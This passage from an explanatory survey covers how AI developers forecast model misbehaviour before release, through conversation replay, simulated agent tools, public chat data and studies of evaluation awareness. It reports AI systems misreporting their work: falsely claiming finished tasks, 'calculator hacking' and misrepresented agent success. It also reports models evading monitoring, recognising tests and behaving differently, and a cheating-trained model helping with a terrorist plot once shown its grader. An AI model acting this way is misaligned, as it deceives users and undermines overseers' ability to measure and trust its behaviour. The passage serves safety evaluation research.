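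All the forecasts also assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ. Attackers change their queries in response to what works. If someone finds the query with a 2% chance of success and posts it online, and 10,000 people each try it once, the model will give about 200 harmful answers. The original forecast does not allow for this because it treats the 100,000 queries as independent draws.

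The experiments also did not reach the scale of a major chatbot. Their largest extrapolations were about a thousandfold, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold extrapolation. In the two-point example, the forecast for the worst of a billion queries is 29%, but an error of a factor of two in the second measurement could move it as low as 9% or as high as 56%.

Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecasts as real queries arrive. They note that data from a trial release can't account for later changes in what users ask.

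## Replaying real conversations before a model is released, from 2025

Jones and colleagues suggested drawing test queries from past use, and OpenAI has a very large supply of past conversations. In December 2025, Marcus Williams and two colleagues at the company published an early method for testing new models on them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, turned this into a forecasting method in June 2026 and compared its forecasts with what happened after release. An unreleased model answers old conversations, and the developer counts how often it misbehaves. The method is meant for failures common enough to appear in a few hundred thousand conversations, while tail forecasts extrapolate to rarer ones.

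### From old conversations to a forecast

*Deployment simulation*, as OpenAI calls the method, takes six steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing information that identifies the user.
2. Cut each conversation just after the chosen message, which removes the old model's reply and everything later.
3. Let the new model write the next reply.
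4. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before, and add any to the list.
5. Have a grading model check each reply for every behaviour on the list, and use the share it flags as the forecast.
6. Freeze the forecast and the grading instructions, then apply the same grading to real conversations after release.

If the grader flags K of N replies, the forecast rate is

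(K + ½)/(N + 1)

The extra half keeps the forecast above zero when the grader flags nothing, much as add-one smoothing did for unseen word pairs. With no flags in 200,000 replies, the formula gives 0.25 per 100,000. The formula adds half a reply for each of the two outcomes, flagged and not flagged, so it adds the equivalent of only one reply in total.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. They tracked 20 behaviours, including disallowed content, such as hate, and misaligned actions, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing it. In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

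The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and use through other companies' software. They also left these out when they measured the real rates, so the results don't show how well the method works in those cases.

The grader was also the same before and after release. If it misses half of all harassment, both the forecast and the measured rate are half of what they should be, and the two still agree. A good forecast therefore predicts how often the grader will flag a behaviour, which may differ from how often the behaviour occurs.

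### Forecasts compared with real use

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared 60 forecasts with real rates, 20 for each release after GPT-5. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, such as a forecast of 15 or 6.7 cases when the real number is 10.

The correlation is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because some behaviours are always much more common than others. The grader flagged fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, but extremist content in only about 5. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation between forecast and real rates is about 0.88, but using GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecast, without any replay, gives about 0.87.

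Predicting changes is harder. Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of tests made from real messages that had caused earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the five cases that only replay got right concerned extremist content, for which Challenging Prompts had produced no failures in any of the four models and so couldn't reveal a change. With smaller changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

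To compare the forecast rates themselves, the team scored each forecast p against the K flagged replies among N real ones:

score = −(K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p))/N

A lower score is better because it means the real count was less surprising under the forecast. Two hypotheses about GPT-5.4 were registered in advance. The first was that replay would score better than assuming GPT-5.2's rates would not change, and the second was that it would score better than estimates from the difficult prompts. Each p-value in the table is the chance of an advantage at least as large as the observed one if replay were no better.

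| Version of the forecasts | Replay against unchanged rates | Replay against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| April 20, after release | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| April 20, with errors corrected | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

After GPT-5.4 came out, the team made the replay more realistic and revised the forecasts, but did not look at the real rates until April 21. They then found mistakes in the data for both comparisons, each of which had favoured replay. Because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, they do not count the 0.047 as confirmation. No version of the forecasts gives significant evidence that replay beats assuming that nothing will change.

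Replay gave a closer estimate than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues point out that large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model. However, a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so it can't rely on replay only for those.

Two bad forecasts worsened the overall score most. For fabricated facts, replay predicted a fall from 268 cases per 100,000 to 127, but the rate rose to 322. For calculator hacking, it predicted a fall of about 85%, from 11.0 cases per 100,000 to 1.7, but the rate tripled to 35.2, which was 21 times the forecast.

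The automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success, in hindsight. It would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model was released. For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. A behaviour with a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 would be expected to occur about 20 times in that many conversations, and would almost certainly occur at least ten times, so the researchers concluded that no new misbehaviour exceeded that rate. This assumes that the search always detects any new misbehaviour that occurs ten times or more, but the only evidence of its sensitivity is that it found one fairly common behaviour.

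### Changed conversations or an unfaithful replay

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after release by having GPT-5.4 answer conversations that people had already had with GPT-5.4. This gave them three rates for each behaviour:

- A, the forecast: GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations
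- B: GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations
- C: GPT-5.4 in real use

Only the conversations differ between A and B, and only the environment differs between B and C. The total error is the product of the two parts:

C/A = (B/A) × (C/B)

Suppose A is 10 cases per 100,000, B is 12 and C is 36. The change in conversations accounts for a factor of 1.2 and the environment for a factor of 3, so the real rate is 3.6 times the forecast. The two errors can also cancel out. If B were 20 and C were 10, the forecast would match the real rate even though each part was off by a factor of 2.

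The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly faithful replay, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main fault was in the software that ran the model during the replay, which differed from the software that served real users. They say they have since fixed this.

A developer can look for such faults before a release by replaying the current model on its own conversations and comparing the results with that model's known rates. This check would miss a fault that affects only the new model, for example because the new model uses a tool in a way the current one never did.

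The finding that changes in the conversations mattered less is based on closely related models released within a few months of each other. Even among these models, a behaviour's rate typically varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think that using only the most recent conversations might have worked better.

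Replaying a single reply is also a simplification, because the old model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, and the user might have responded differently to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent may call tools hundreds of times in one session, and the results depend on files, websites and services that have since changed. Nobody can restore all of these to their earlier state. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast.

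Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the new model. The simulator could consult:

- the original session, so that a repeated command got the same result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of real tool calls and responses from other sessions
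- read-only versions of online services

A judge based on GPT-5.4 compared a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, about the rate expected from guessing.

That result applies to one judge, and a stronger model may notice flaws that GPT-5.4 missed. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledged that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal that a situation is artificial and influence a model's behaviour. The record of the original session is also less useful when the new model acts very differently, yet the forecast is meant to detect changes in behaviour. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. For GPT-5.5, the researchers published forecasts but did not compare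 them with real use.

### Replay with public conversations

Outside evaluators can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, in place of ChatGPT's private records, which they can't use. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. On average, the resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

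*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, although the conversations predate the behaviour. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, so the researchers also hid it from the grader. The average error for misaligned actions rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

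The forecasts were much worse for the six behaviours closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the other categories. That multiple is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 across all misaligned actions, since the six make up most of that group. It may come from raw rates without the extra half, where one rate close to zero can produce a very large ratio. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but a separate measure that allows for small counts also showed significantly worse forecasts for the six.

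One likely reason is that WildChat contains little work of that kind. In about 67% of the sampled conversations the user had sent at most two messages, and 3% consisted of only a greeting. Better public data on agents are starting to appear. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. Zhang measured agents already in use, but evaluators could try replaying sessions like these with a new model.

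Public conversations also let evaluators compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to check the answers for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and their WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Petri is meant to uncover serious problems such as deception, while most WildChat conversations are mundane. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect ordinary weaknesses, such as handling uncertainty badly. They also note that GPT-5.4 may favour OpenAI's models because OpenAI made it.

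### Recognising a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, the test doesn't measure how it behaves in real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 experiment in which nine models were asked to tell tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect accuracy gives 1, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents.

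Replay removes many of the clues that a model is being tested, because a real user wrote the messages. To measure the effect, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 replay its own conversations and take several traditional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then classified each transcript as real use or a test. Another monitor looked for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might want.

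| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 100.0% | 61.9% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100.0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.9% | 0.8% |

The classifier relied mainly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

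These results come from replayed chats in which the same model continued its own conversations, so they don't show that a newer model would be equally unaware of being tested in a simulated coding session. Monitors that read a model's reasoning also miss any recognition of a test that the model doesn't write down. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic has said its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

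Models are showing more signs of recognising when they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user cheema cites Anthropic's figures from tools that examine a model's internal workings. Awareness of a test appeared to influence a specific choice in 43% of the automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. OpenAI found more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, while most of the model's alignment scores stayed about the same. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time.

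### Worse behaviour in tests than in use

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a November 2026 study at OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen examined whether coding agents respect warnings they come across during a task. They compared a safety test with similar situations in anonymised records of real use, and all six models did worse in the test. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that models behave better when they know someone is watching.

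The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Mentions of being tested appeared in the models' reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model, and even in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

The agents' behavior depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they suspected a test. They respected the warning in 46.1% of all test attempts. The rate was 61.3% when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting *prompt injection*, malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. An agent that expects prompt injection has a reason to ignore the warning, because a warning in a file can look like a planted instruction.

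The cases that are easy to interpret may also be easy to handle, so those percentages alone don't prove that the guess caused the behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the agents. Saying that the situation was a test made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective or an incorrect one changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. This is good evidence that beliefs about the objective affect behaviour in the test. The size of the gap with real use is less certain, because the test cases only approximately matched real ones.

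Other experiments have found test scores that were too favourable. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that making models less aware of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and making them more aware reduced it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment with the opposite result. Researchers trained a version of Claude on tasks that rewarded cheating. It still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but they could get it to help by telling it that it would be graded and showing it the grader.

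An evaluator therefore can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by subtracting a fixed amount from every safety score. The direction of the error depends on what the model has learned about tests and the behavior it predicts a particular test will reward. Comparisons between models may be more reliable than the scores themselves. OpenAI notes that in Hsu and Arnesen's study, models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use.

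### New uses, rare failures and private records

Old conversations show what people asked of the previous model. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, requests for it may be missing from those conversations, and replaying more of them won't help. OpenAI found this kind of gap with a model that works on long tasks. It paused the model's internal use after several incidents and found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs. The company now says that tests should match the mix and length of real tasks. It built new tests from the observed failures, and improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in use.

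Replaying conversations can miss rare failures even when people's uses of the model stay the same. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations most likely to produce failures, then correcting the estimate with importance weights.

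The best forecasts also depend on private records, so outsiders can't repeat them. A partial remedy is to let independent evaluators work inside the company. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the research group Transluce in November 2026, describes a six-week trial in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI's offices. They will examine how well the company's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception, and report their findings to both OpenAI and the public.
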